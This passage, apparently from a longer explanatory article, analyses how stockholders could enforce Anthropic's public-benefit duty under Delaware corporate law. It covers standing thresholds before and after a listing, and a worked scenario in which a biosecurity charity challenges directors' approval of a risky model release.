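The duty is also loose, since it requires directors to balance three interests without saying how much weight each should get. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) says that the filing gives the company "wiggle room". OpenAI's directors must ignore profit in safety decisions, but Delaware's general rule does not require this of Anthropic's directors.

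Only stockholders can enforce the duty. Under Section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. So the teacher in Manila has no claim here either unless she is a stockholder.

Section 367 requires the stockholders who sue to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need only 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

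In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Because it was still private, a claimant needed to own 2% of the company, or $19.3 billion of stock if every share was worth the same. Only a handful of investors could have owned that much, and most of them did business with Anthropic. After the listing, 2% was worth about $30 billion, but a claimant needed only $2 million of stock. At $83 a share, that is 24,097 shares, or slightly more than 0.0001% of the company. A thousand people with $2,000 each could meet the threshold together, and so could a small charity with a good endowment.

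The listing therefore cut the cost of the minimum holding by a factor of almost 10,000. Anthropic went public to raise money, but doing so also gave critics a way to sue that they did not have when it was private.

The claimants' shares must be worth at least $2 million on the day the suit begins, so a scandal that lowers the share price can take away their standing. If Anthropic's shares fell by a fifth, to $66.40, a group with 24,097 shares would own only $1.6 million of stock and would need about 6,000 more shares. Stockholders would most likely sue on the company's behalf, and to do that they must also have owned shares when the directors made the decision being challenged. They must normally ask the board to act first, or explain why asking would be useless.

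The trust itself could not bring the case. It is a stockholder, but its only share has no economic rights and is worth far less than $2 million. The trustees would have to replace directors instead, which is a quicker remedy if they are willing to use it.

#### A charity with 30,000 shares

Suppose a charity that works against biological weapons buys 30,000 Anthropic shares at $83 each, for about $2.5 million. The next year, Anthropic's safety staff warn that a new model could help an amateur make a virus. The directors approve the model's release after a ten-minute call, without reading the warning, and the charity sues.

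The charity has a respectable case. Delaware law protects a director's balancing decision if it was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". These directors did not inform themselves. The judge might declare that they had broken their duty and order them to consider the matter properly. The judge could also stop the release in the meantime if the danger was serious and the charity had sued in time. Even an unsuccessful case might make public emails and board papers that would otherwise stay private, as Musk's did.

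Now suppose the directors spent two days on the warning, questioned the scientists who wrote it and decided that the model's medical uses justified the risk. The charity would almost certainly lose, because the judge would ask only whether any sensible person could have struck that balance, not whether it was the right one. Delaware does not treat owning stock in a PBC as a conflict of interest by itself, so Daniela and Dario Amodei, the founders on the board, could vote on the release even with about $20 billion each at stake.

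The charity should not expect money. A company can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, and that protection usually covers a failure to balance unless there was a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. If directors had to pay in a suit on the company's behalf, the money would go to Anthropic, not to the people the virus had harmed. The court would not appoint new directors, and it could not use this duty to make the trustees appoint them.

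An investor who wanted faster profits could use section 367 just as easily. A hedge fund with $2 million of stock could claim that the directors had delayed a model for humanity's sake and ignored the stockholders. Its claim would face the same test, which is lenient toward directors and so also protects those who put safety first.

If the charity won because of the ten-minute call, the directors could hold a longer meeting, read the warning and approve the release again.
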